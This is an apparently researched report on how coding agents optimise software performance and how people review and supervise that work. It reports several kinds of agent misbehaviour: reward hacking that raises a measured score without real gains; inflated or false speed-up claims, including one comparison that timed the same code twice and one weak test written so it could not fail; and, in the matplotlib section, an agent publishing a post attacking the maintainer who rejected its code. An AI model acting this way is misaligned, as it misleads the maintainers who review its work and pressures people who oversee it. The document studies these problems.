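An agent that searches for higher scores will also keep finding gaps in the current checks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of runs by agents that optimise code, describes how an agent can raise an easily measured score while performance on the real goal stays the same or gets worse. The study detects this with a separate, more realistic set of tasks. Such hidden tests are a stronger defence than a list of known tricks because they can expose a trick nobody has thought of. But they work only to the extent that they resemble real use, and many of the failures in *FastKernels* came from conditions that even tests based on recorded calls had left out.

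However many checks are run, someone still has to decide what counts as better. *FastKernels* scores both throughput (how much work a system completes per second) and latency (how long each request takes). With its default weights, a change that improves one and worsens the other by the same factor gets no credit. *FastKernels* calls this weighting a value judgement and lets users choose another. A company that processes documents overnight might reasonably ignore latency, but one that runs a voice assistant could not. Once someone has chosen the weights, a program can apply them to every candidate. Baidu's team set no weight for memory, energy or readability, so these could count only when a person approved the final version.

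## Whether human reviewers catch bad performance changes

A reviewer can weigh things that a harness ignores, but that helps only if the reviewer notices problems. Google's record with ECO doesn't show whether reviewers do, because nobody tested the changes they rejected. Public code repositories allow a better test because both the old and new versions remain available after the decision. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues reported rerunning 53 performance fixes by coding agents, only some of which maintainers had merged.

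### The 1,262 fixes

The 53 come from a larger set of 1,262, which the researchers drew from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. The version they used has 71,677 requests, submitted up to October 2025 to repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). They found the performance fixes in three steps:

1. A text filter searched titles and descriptions for phrases typical of performance problems, which left 7,660 candidates.
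2. Two language models labelled each candidate independently, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 1,613.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these independently, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories.

A fix counted only if its main change was meant to save time, memory or another resource when the product runs. This excluded new features whose descriptions mentioned speed in passing and changes that only make a project's tests run faster. The text filter probably missed about a tenth of the real fixes. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex wrote almost three quarters of the fixes in the set, and the rest came from Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Jules.

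### Quick merges and silent rejections

Of the 1,262 requests, 625 were merged, 480 were closed without being merged, and 157 were still open. Excluding open requests, the merge rate was 57%. Qi and colleagues call every request closed without a merge a rejection, whatever the reason.

Half of the merges happened within about an hour, while the median rejection took about a day. Merges were fast partly because the people who operate Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually merge the agents' pull requests themselves. These agents submit pull requests through their operators' accounts. Operators merged 306 fixes by their own agents, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comments.

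In one case, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening the pull request. The fix was supposed to store a recording's frequency data so that the program would not recalculate it when a user zoomed in. The new code checks a stored field before reusing the data but never sets that field, so the program still recalculates every time.

Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the 480 rejections. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), a faulty or slower result (8%), an objection to the design (6%) and doubt about the gain (6%). In most of the inactivity cases, Devin closed its own request after a week without activity. Maintainers asked for a measurement in only 13 rejections.

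Reviewers who gave reasons sometimes caught problems that timing measurements would have missed. In the monitoring project Thoth, Copilot postponed loading some heavy components until the program received its first INIT command, and reported that loading time had fallen from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The measurement may well have been right, but the maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load the components, only later.

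A reviewer on a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim asked Copilot what its new cache would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The maintainer of GitButler, a tool for managing code versions, rejected another Copilot fix because the program's query system already had a cache.

### Running rejected fixes again

To find out whether maintainers had turned down real improvements, the researchers drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven could not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For the other 23, a Claude Opus agent ran the same workload three times on the old code and three times on the new. The agent had the claims from each request but not the maintainers' decision.

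A claim held if the measured improvement was at least half of the claimed one:

m − 1 ≥ (c − 1)/2

Here c is the claimed speed-up and m is the measured one. For example, a claim of 2× needed a measured speed-up of at least 1.5×. A claim without a number needed a measured speed-up of 1.2×.

Six of the 23 performance claims held, four held in part, and 13 did not. The median speed-up across all 23 fixes was 1.02×. Of the 13 fixes whose claims did not hold, six ran slower than the old code and five made no measurable difference. One change to a database program made a query 80 times slower. A cache for the 3D software Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The before-and-after comparison in that request had measured the same version of the code twice. In another request, the described improvement was missing from the code, so the old and new programs were identical.

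Maintainers had also rejected some good work. One fix cut the number of chart redraws by a factor of 37, and another removed a loop that made 20,000 needless browser calls when a page loaded. However, a faster fix was not always a good one. A fix to an AI browsing tool ran 1.19× as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page.

### Running merged fixes again

Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly. They ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes, alternating between old and new code. They counted a fix as effective if the new code was at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any number given in the fix's description.

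Of the 30 fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine failed, including three that ran slower than the old code. Only ten had a specific number in the claim, and four of those reached it.

The result often depended on workload size. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a search through every key with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the request's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes.

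The researchers also generated tests that reached the changed lines, ran them on both versions and compared the output. The output differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 changed the program's behaviour in a way the description did not mention, and in ten of those the new code failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function was meant to handle.

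Some of these faults are serious, including three in code that maintainers merged. The new search in java-util could miss a key if the keys were added in descending order, which the project later fixed. In another project, a rate limit on client requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. A change to a permission check let a failed condition in one role cancel a permission that the role should have inherited.

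The tests that came with the fixes gave little warning of problems. The researchers could run them on the old code in 28 cases. The old code passed in 17 of those, so a pass did not show that the fix was present. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that the old code failed for a performance reason. In four cases the tests failed on the merged version.

### Why the two results cannot be compared

It is tempting to set 18 out of 30 beside 6 out of 23 and conclude that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. Qi and colleagues warn against this because the two tests differ in almost every respect:

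| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | random draw from requests that reported a measurement | chosen by judgement from requests that changed a test and were practical to run |
| Workload | for 16 of 23, one that the agent built | the same operation at three sizes |
| Runs per version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Needed if the request claimed a number | half the claimed improvement | the claimed number, within measurement error |
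| Needed if it claimed none | 1.2× | at least 5% faster |
| Met the standard | 6 of 23 | 18 of 30 |
| Smaller gain | 4 | 3 |
| No gain, or slower | 13 | 9 |

The same fix could pass the standard for rejected fixes and fail the one for merged fixes, or the reverse. If a fix claims a 2× speed-up and the true speed-up is 1.6×, it passes the standard for rejected fixes but fails the one for merged fixes. If it claims no number and the true speed-up is 1.1×, it fails the first and passes the second. Since 20 of the 30 merged fixes claimed no number, the easier standard applied to most of them.

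The workloads the agent built are another weakness. An agent that has to invent a small test for the changed code may choose inputs too small to show the gain, as the request's own test did in java-util. It may also time only the changed lines and find a speed-up that would be invisible in the whole program. The results could therefore understate or overstate the gains. The requirement that each merged fix be practical to run favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so the nine failures may overstate the problem.

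Both samples are also small. Even if each were perfectly random, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 13% to 46% for the rejected fixes and about 42% to 75% for the merged ones. Judging how well maintainers choose would require random samples of both kinds, tested in the same way. The merged sample does show that maintainers accept some changes that bring no performance gain and others that alter results without anyone saying so.

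### The project's history with the agent

If maintainers seldom measure a fix, something else has to explain their decisions. Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected fixes on dozens of properties, and the project's past dealings with agents mattered most. Acceptance rose with the number of requests by the same agent that the project had already merged:

| Earlier requests by the same agent | Performance fixes merged |
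|---|---|
| None submitted | 37% |
| Some submitted, none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Maintainers also merged a larger share of performance fixes in projects that had merged more of the earlier requests from all agents. They merged 33% of the fixes in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. With the agent, the size of the change and other properties held constant, the odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high in a project that had merged every earlier request as in one that had merged none. A fix with a 20% chance of acceptance in a project that had merged none would have about a 77% chance in one that had merged them all.

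This is not necessarily prejudice, since a project that has merged twenty requests from an agent may have learned which tasks to give it. Where the agent's operator decides whether to merge, the record partly reflects that person's habit of merging their own agent's work.

The kind of inefficiency, the attached measurements and the tests made no detectable difference to whether maintainers accepted a fix. They accepted 51% of the fixes that had a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that changed no tests. Earlier, in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) had found that acceptance varied considerably with the type of optimisation. Low-level changes were accepted most often in that study, but Codex wrote more than 90% of them, so some of the variation may come from the agent. When Qi's team classified the methods by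 hand, the only one that stood out was postponing work until later, as the fix in Thoth did. Maintainers accepted just 40% of those fixes.

Deletions made up a median of 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within individual agents and projects. Maintainers seem to prefer a fix that rewrites existing code to one that adds a new cache or helper beside it. The researchers also showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged fix with a rejected one from the same project and agent. Without seeing the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly because it was easier to read and its claims were more modest. The model may have been trained on some of these public requests, but the result suggests that maintainers respond to the quality of the code, if not to its measured speed.

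### Requests from agents and from people

A newer study by Peng and colleagues extends the record to June 2026. It compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, drawn from the same group of repositories, with equal numbers in every week. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the people's. The optimisations were similar, but the agents' changes were larger, with a median of about 130 changed lines against 81. Among merged requests, projects accepted the agents' sooner, after a median of 5 hours compared with 19 for people's.

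The gap does not have to mean that the agents' code was worse. Qi and colleagues examined pull requests of all kinds in five repositories from the first half of 2025, when projects merged 41% of those from agents (nearly all Devin's) and 80% of those from people. Once somebody other than the author had approved a request, projects merged 95% of those from agents and 96% of those from people. Agents' requests received that approval less often (35% against 53%). Of the requests that nobody else had approved, 61% of those from people were still merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of those from agents. Part of the difference in merge rates therefore comes from people merging their own requests without another person's approval.

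Two pull requests to crewAI, a library for building AI agents, show how little the code itself can affect whether a change is accepted. The AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that added the same results to a prompt twice. The only response was an AI-written comment posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

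### Rejections for reasons other than the code

Cases like Devin's are common across all kinds of work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 agent requests that people had reviewed, in repositories with at least 500 stars. They read 353 of the rejected ones in detail, including the comments, test results and later commits, and sorted them by cause:

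- In 35.7%, the agent had clearly failed. Tests did not pass, for example, or a reviewer said that the change did not work.
- In 31.2%, the cause lay in the project's workflow. The request duplicated another, a different change had replaced it, it had gone inactive, or someone had submitted it as a trial or in the wrong place.
- In 33.1%, there was no visible reason.

The proportions varied by agent. Clear failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. Some of the requests counted as reviewed may not have been reviewed, because the researchers meant to exclude requests without human comments, yet they describe many of the unexplained cases as closed without any comment.

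These figures cover all kinds of tasks, so the shares for performance work may differ. Even so, some of the 23 rejected fixes that Qi's team reran may have been closed because nobody looked at them. Many of the claims made for those fixes were false, but that does not mean a maintainer had spotted the problem.

Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged requests from agents. Of these, 15.4% were merged only after reviewers had asked for revisions or made changes themselves, mostly concerning missing tests, build settings and the project's conventions. Another 79.1% showed no sign of a reviewer changing anything.

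### The matplotlib request

A performance change can also be unwelcome when nobody disputes the code. On 10 February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun sent a small speed improvement to matplotlib, the standard Python charting library. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was answering an issue marked "Good first issue", a label projects use for small tasks that suit newcomers.

The change replaced a NumPy function, which combines columns of numbers, with a faster equivalent. According to the copy of the request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the time per call fell from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds in one case and from 20.63 to 13.18 in another. The agent took these figures from the issue. These are speed-ups of about 1.3× and 1.6×, but a program would have to make more than 100,000 calls to save one second. The timings do not measure how much faster a chart would appear.

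The two functions are equivalent only for some array shapes, so the agent had limited the change to places where it judged the swap safe. In *First Open Source Contribution*, crabby-rathbun (2026) wrote that such mechanical replacements are dangerous and that it should have tested the code locally before submitting it. By then the project's automatic checks had passed.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes the closure as routine. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code and show that they understand it, a rule the maintainers adopted after a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The issue was also open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh does not mention any fault in the code.

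The agent responded with a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and argued that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The agent later apologised. Shambaugh thinks that probably nobody told it to write the post.

That argument has some force for an urgent fix, which benefits users equally whoever writes it. It is weaker here because the speed-up was small and merging the agent's version would have taken away a newcomer's chance to learn how the project works. The rule about understanding also has a practical purpose, since someone has to answer questions about the code when it fails. This would probably count as a workflow rejection in the scheme Peralta's team used, and no benchmark could have changed the outcome.

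### The evidence that comes with a request

Most projects do accept agents' work, so their maintainers have to judge the claims in it. By mid-2026 nearly every performance request offered some support for its claim. Peng and colleagues found it in 82.3% of the agents' requests and 80.6% of the people's. They use the term validation for this support, and it covers reasoning as well as measurement:

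| Main evidence, where there was any | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Profile | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Informal report | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Reasoning can be enough to judge a change that plainly removes work, such as a repeated database query. It is less reliable for caches or parallel code, where the result depends on the workload. People seemed to make this distinction, since they offered evidence less often for simple clean-ups (73.5%) than for other performance changes (82.8%). Agents offered evidence at about the same rate for both.

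Among requests with evidence, 49.1% of the agents' and 47.6% of the people's contained no performance figure. Across all requests, only about four in ten gave a maintainer any number to check. These shares are approximate because the researchers searched for figures by computer, which misses those in screenshots and linked pages and sometimes counts a setting as a result.

Drawbacks were reported even less often. Of 96 pull requests that added caching or buffering and reported an improvement in speed or data traffic, only 17 also reported higher memory use. Agents and people were equally likely to leave this out.

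These results differ from those of the team's pilot study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which used data up to August 2025. In the pilot, 45.7% of the agents' requests and 63.6% of the people's came with evidence, which suggested that agents were much less careful. One agent claimed a 7,400× speed-up without supplying any benchmark code.

Agents have since come to use benchmarks more often. Benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated requests in the second quarter of 2025 and 60.1% a year later, close to the people's 58.7%. But the pilot's sample probably exaggerated the early gap. It had only 83 human requests, all from repositories with at least 500 stars, while the 324 agent requests came from repositories with as few as 100. In the first half of the larger study's period, the gap was under five percentage points.

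More benchmarks in the descriptions do not prove that agents measure more carefully. Peng's team did not run the code, and they point out that agents may have learned to write reports that look like those of human developers. Qi's team reran rejected fixes, all of which had included a reported measurement, and more than half of the claims failed.

### What a reviewer would need to see

A maintainer needs a measurement that someone else can repeat, with the exact old and new versions, the command, the inputs, the machine, and enough alternating runs of the two versions to show the noise. The inputs should include the size that users have, a smaller one and a larger one, because testing a single size would have been misleading for several merged fixes.

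The request should also show how much of the program's total time the changed code takes. In the Skyrim case, the reviewer asked the project's owner whether there was "any evidence this was a hot path", meaning code that runs often enough to matter. A profile would provide that evidence, but very few requests rely on one.

A performance test is useful only if the old code fails it. In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allows 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in about 41 microseconds. The code could become more than 2,000 times slower and still pass. Running each new test on the old version would reveal this problem.

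Speed tests should also come with a comparison of the two versions' output on new inputs that reach every changed line. That comparison found the 14 undeclared changes in behaviour, which the requests' own tests had missed. If a change adds a cache, the maintainer should see how much extra memory it uses as well as how much time it saves, and should know when the program discards old data.

Software can prepare most of this before a person opens the request. The agent that reran the rejected fixes needed only one isolated environment and at most 30 minutes for each to show that most of the claims did not hold. But an agent that writes the fix, the workload and the test may make the same wrong assumption in all three, so it is safer to have someone who knows how people use the program choose the workload, or at least confirm it.

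Even good measurements would leave some questions for maintainers to answer. The maintainer of Thoth had to know that every session starts with an INIT, and matplotlib's maintainers had to decide whom the task was for. None of these studies tested whether maintainers decide better when a request includes stronger evidence. A fair trial would add repeatable measurements and output comparisons to only some requests, then compare how many faulty changes maintainers merged from each group.

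## What supervision costs the people who do it

Studies of performance work rarely count the hours an expert spends improving an agent's work. Oliaro and colleagues counted the messages their expert sent to KernelSeek (162 in about seven weeks), but a one-sentence message may follow an hour spent reading a profile. Studies of people who use coding agents for all kinds of software work provide fuller evidence. They show what supervision requires in general, though they only suggest what it would require of an expert tuning a kernel.

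### Before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place in July and August 2025. Every participant used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers at other firms hesitated to discuss confidential work.

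Developers did much of the supervision before the agent started. They set its permissions, listed files it must never delete, and maintained a file of instructions about the project. They also planned the task with the agent, correcting its plan and dividing the work into pieces they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the central lines of code and left the rest to the agent. Developers did this work partly to have less to check later, but they found it hard to know how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the task had become more work than doing it.

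Most developers did very little during a run beyond glancing at the agent's log or noticing that it was taking unusually long, because the tasks were small and finished quickly. If the agent had gone wrong, redirecting it often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting a ten-minute task loses little work, but KernelSeek's run on the H200 took 68 hours, so a restart would have lost far more. Its expert steered the agent during the run instead.

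Developers talked most about reviewing the result. They had to understand code they had not written, and one of them spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after every repair, because the agent might have changed something else. In performance work, each repair also requires a new measurement, so a correction that takes a minute to type can lead to another review by the expert and another hour of machine time.

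### Four rules of thumb

Since the developers could not check everything, they relied on four assumptions when they reviewed an agent's work:

- If the plan is sound, the agent has done what the plan describes.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the changes and the agent's summary will reveal any problem.
- On unfamiliar ground, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness, but the adaptations are risky in performance work. Claude Opus 4.8 did not fully follow its written instructions in the Muon task, and the tests that came with merged performance fixes missed many changes in behaviour.

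The fourth assumption matters most when someone without performance knowledge has to judge an optimisation. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had known for less than a month. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if both models make the same mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two models checked each other's diagnoses and agreed on the wrong bottleneck for five programs.

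### Why developers step in, and what tires them

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, careless or otherwise unsuitable. About 64% of the respondents lived in the United States. All of them currently used agents, so the survey leaves out people who had given up on them.

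The most common reason developers stepped in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. In the terms used for performance work, most of these interventions are steering, which requires someone who knows what the program is supposed to do.

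How much autonomy an agent gets depends a good deal on who is using it. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and average differences between activities for 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in how developers treat particular activities. Two experts in the same company may therefore supervise the same optimisation very differently, so a team that wants a common standard has to agree on one.

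Most respondents (83%) said that agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding mentally, and half the sample reported both. An expert in charge of a long search has to do all three of the most demanding activities: understanding code that someone else had written (59%), keeping track of changes across files and sessions (58%), and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was right (57%).

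Tiredness may also affect what people accept. Half the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among those who found it demanding to monitor an agent while doing other work, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and a survey can't show which came first.

Fewer interruptions might help. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted an agent to check in at important milestones. Performance work has natural milestones, such as the end of a benchmark or the start of a plateau, so an expert doesn't need to watch the agent during the hours in between.

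### Commands that leave no trace in the code

Besides writing code, agents run commands, install software and read files, often asking permission first. Code review does not cover these actions. Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without looking closely. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type without looking closely. The share among the other respondents was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

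Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the agents' requests, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards. Only 20% of the sample logged or audited what agents did. Approving a request without a close look is not always a mistake, since some actions are familiar and harmless.

The survey did not cover profilers or benchmarks, but they make the gap more serious. A profiler often needs administrator rights to observe the operating system and the processor's internal counters. An agent may lock the processor's clock speed, empty caches or stop other programs to get steadier timings. It may also record live requests containing customers' data to get a realistic workload. On a shared server, such commands can interrupt other people's work or expose private information, and none of them appears in the changed code.

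Changes to the machine's settings can invalidate the result. If an agent raises the clock speed after timing the old version and before timing the new one, the new version looks faster even if its code is no better. Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that much smaller differences in the set-up can also mislead. A reviewer who sees only the code and the final number can't detect such changes, but could if a log of every command were kept with each timing.

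In 59% of answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, respondents asked for limits on what an agent can reach, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. A dedicated test machine that holds no customer data and can be restored to a known state would meet much of this demand. It would also reduce the number of requests a person has to read.

### Whether supervised work takes less time

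The best-known measurement of developers' time is now dated. It comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI, which was mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

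In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The researchers labelled screen recordings and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

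METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial. According to METR (2026), tasks with AI took these ten an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out no effect.

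METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial missed tasks where AI might have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put others off.

Timing developers' work had also become difficult, because some of them worked on something else while an agent was running. The same problem would arise in any study of performance work, where one measurement can take more than an hour. The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of the expert's effort. A fair measure would include the time spent reading, deciding, typing, and getting back into a problem after doing something else.

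Later evidence on time consists mostly of people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. An increase in value is also not the same as time saved, because people may use an agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

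*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of JetBrains staff. Technical employees reported that coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours a week. Of the 67 useful comments about lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking it. Agents had increased mental load for 31% of respondents and reduced it for 51%.

The 10 hours exclude time that other people lose. In the same survey, 55% of respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to face this than others (73% against 50%). They are also the people a company would probably ask to approve a difficult optimisation.

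Studies that look beyond self-reports in specialised fields have not always found a gain from using AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an industrial trial in which robotics developers did not finish more tasks, finish sooner or produce solutions that worked better with an agent than without one. Their code was worse with the agent, but the gap shrank from the first day of the trial to the second. Many of the developers were new to agents, and performance experts may also need practice before supervising one saves them any time.

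The kind of work developers do is changing more clearly than the amount. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and those who answered both times had shifted towards checking it. Some had become less cautious over the months, while others found that they had to do more and more checking.

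### Twice as many changes to review

When agents speed up coding, the extra work can fall to people who never chose to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

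The company's total number of requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The requests had also become longer, with a median of 61 changed lines instead of 35. The company coped largely by giving the work to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
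| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The median reviewer still commented in roughly three reviews a month but approved about twice as many requests as before without commenting. After controlling for author, month and request size, He and colleagues found that requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

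The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this share would be a poor test for performance work, because a fix that brings no speed-up usually breaks nothing. Nobody then has a reason to reverse it, and it can stay in the program as extra code to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company that placed no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5× to individual developers' use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

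The work of people who direct many agents at once may get even less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, although that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among people running many agents at once, the review rate was below 30%.

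Individual reviews of agents' code also seem to take more discussion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, March 2026). In 6,519 of them, a person started the review of code that an agent had written. These conversations were 11.8% longer than reviews of human code, which averaged 1.76 comments. The difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations, which is little extra work unless there are many conversations.

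The extra comments did not always achieve much. In one case, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then said it couldn't create one, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. After the first round of human comments, 47.6% of conversations about human code ended with a related change to the code, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. These are not final results, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past that point. Pull requests closed without a merge also count as unchanged, and projects merge fewer of the agents' requests.

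### When the expert's hours pay for themselves

A company that pays for its own computing can set the cost of supervision against the saving:

months to break even = (expert hours × hourly cost) / (monthly computing cost × share saved)

In a hypothetical case, an expert spends 20 hours on an optimisation at $150 an hour, for a total of $3,000. The program costs $10,000 a month to run, and the change cuts that by 5%, saving $500 a month. The company recovers the cost of the expert's time in six months. If it replaces the program after four months, it loses $1,000.

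The share saved is a share of the whole bill, so Amdahl's law applies. If the bill is proportional to running time, the share saved is 1 − 1/S, where S is the speed-up of the whole program. Doubling the speed of a part that takes 10% of the running time therefore saves 5%. The company saves this money only if it can give up or reuse the computing time that the change frees.

Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal, as these variations on the example show:

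| Assumption | Saved per month | Time to recover $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $500 | 6 months |
| The program costs only $1,000 a month | $50 | 5 years |
| The program costs $1 million a month | $50,000 | about 2 days |
| Half of such changes turn out to save nothing | $250 on average | 12 months |
| The agent alone would have saved 4% | $100 | 30 months |

The last row is for a different question from the others. A company should count the whole saving when judging whether the optimisation is worth the money, but only what the expert adds to the agent's own result when judging whether the expert is. An expert who raises the saving from 4% to 5% contributes $100 of the $500 that the finished program saves each month.

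The calculation should also include model charges, though they may be the smaller part of the cost. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, which would buy less than six hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Agarwal and colleagues also call engineers' time the larger cost. In a long autonomous search, model charges may be larger, and the company then has to add the cost of the model and test machines to the $3,000.

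The formula leaves out benefits that do not reduce the bill, such as a shorter wait for customers, and work that comes later, such as maintaining more complicated code. It also works badly for volunteer projects like Pillow, where the maintainers do the work and the users get the savings. A change can be well worth making overall but still be a poor use of a maintainer's time.

### Whether experts keep the skill

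If agents do most of the optimising, experts get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. She argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, watching over a system they no longer operate, and that the less often the system fails, the less practice they get at noticing when it does. Wu and colleagues apply her argument to coding agents. For performance work, it implies that experts could get worse at spotting missed bottlenecks just as these become rarer and harder to see.

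Developers worry about losing their skills, but so far there is no evidence that performance experts have lost theirs. Of the 21 experienced users in the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 feared that subtle bugs would get through review. In the survey of 203 developers, 51% sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. To measure any loss, researchers would have to test experts repeatedly over several years on programs with known bottlenecks, and compare those who still optimise by hand with those who only supervise.

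The risk probably depends on what the supervisor does. The questions KernelSeek's expert asked required the same judgements as finding a missed bottleneck. Florath noticed the useful change to NumPy's `as_series` while reading a faulty proposal closely. Someone who mainly approves finished requests gets much less practice. An expert could still get some by reading the raw profile and writing down a diagnosis before looking at the agent's.

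Newcomers face a harder problem, because they have no earlier experience to preserve. The experts who supervise agents today learned by profiling slow programs and making changes that failed. Beginners used to get that experience from small optimisations, which are also the easiest to hand to an agent. Matplotlib's maintainers kept one such task for people, which slightly delayed the speed-up. A company that wants performance experts in ten years may have to do the same with some of its work, and treat the delay as part of training.
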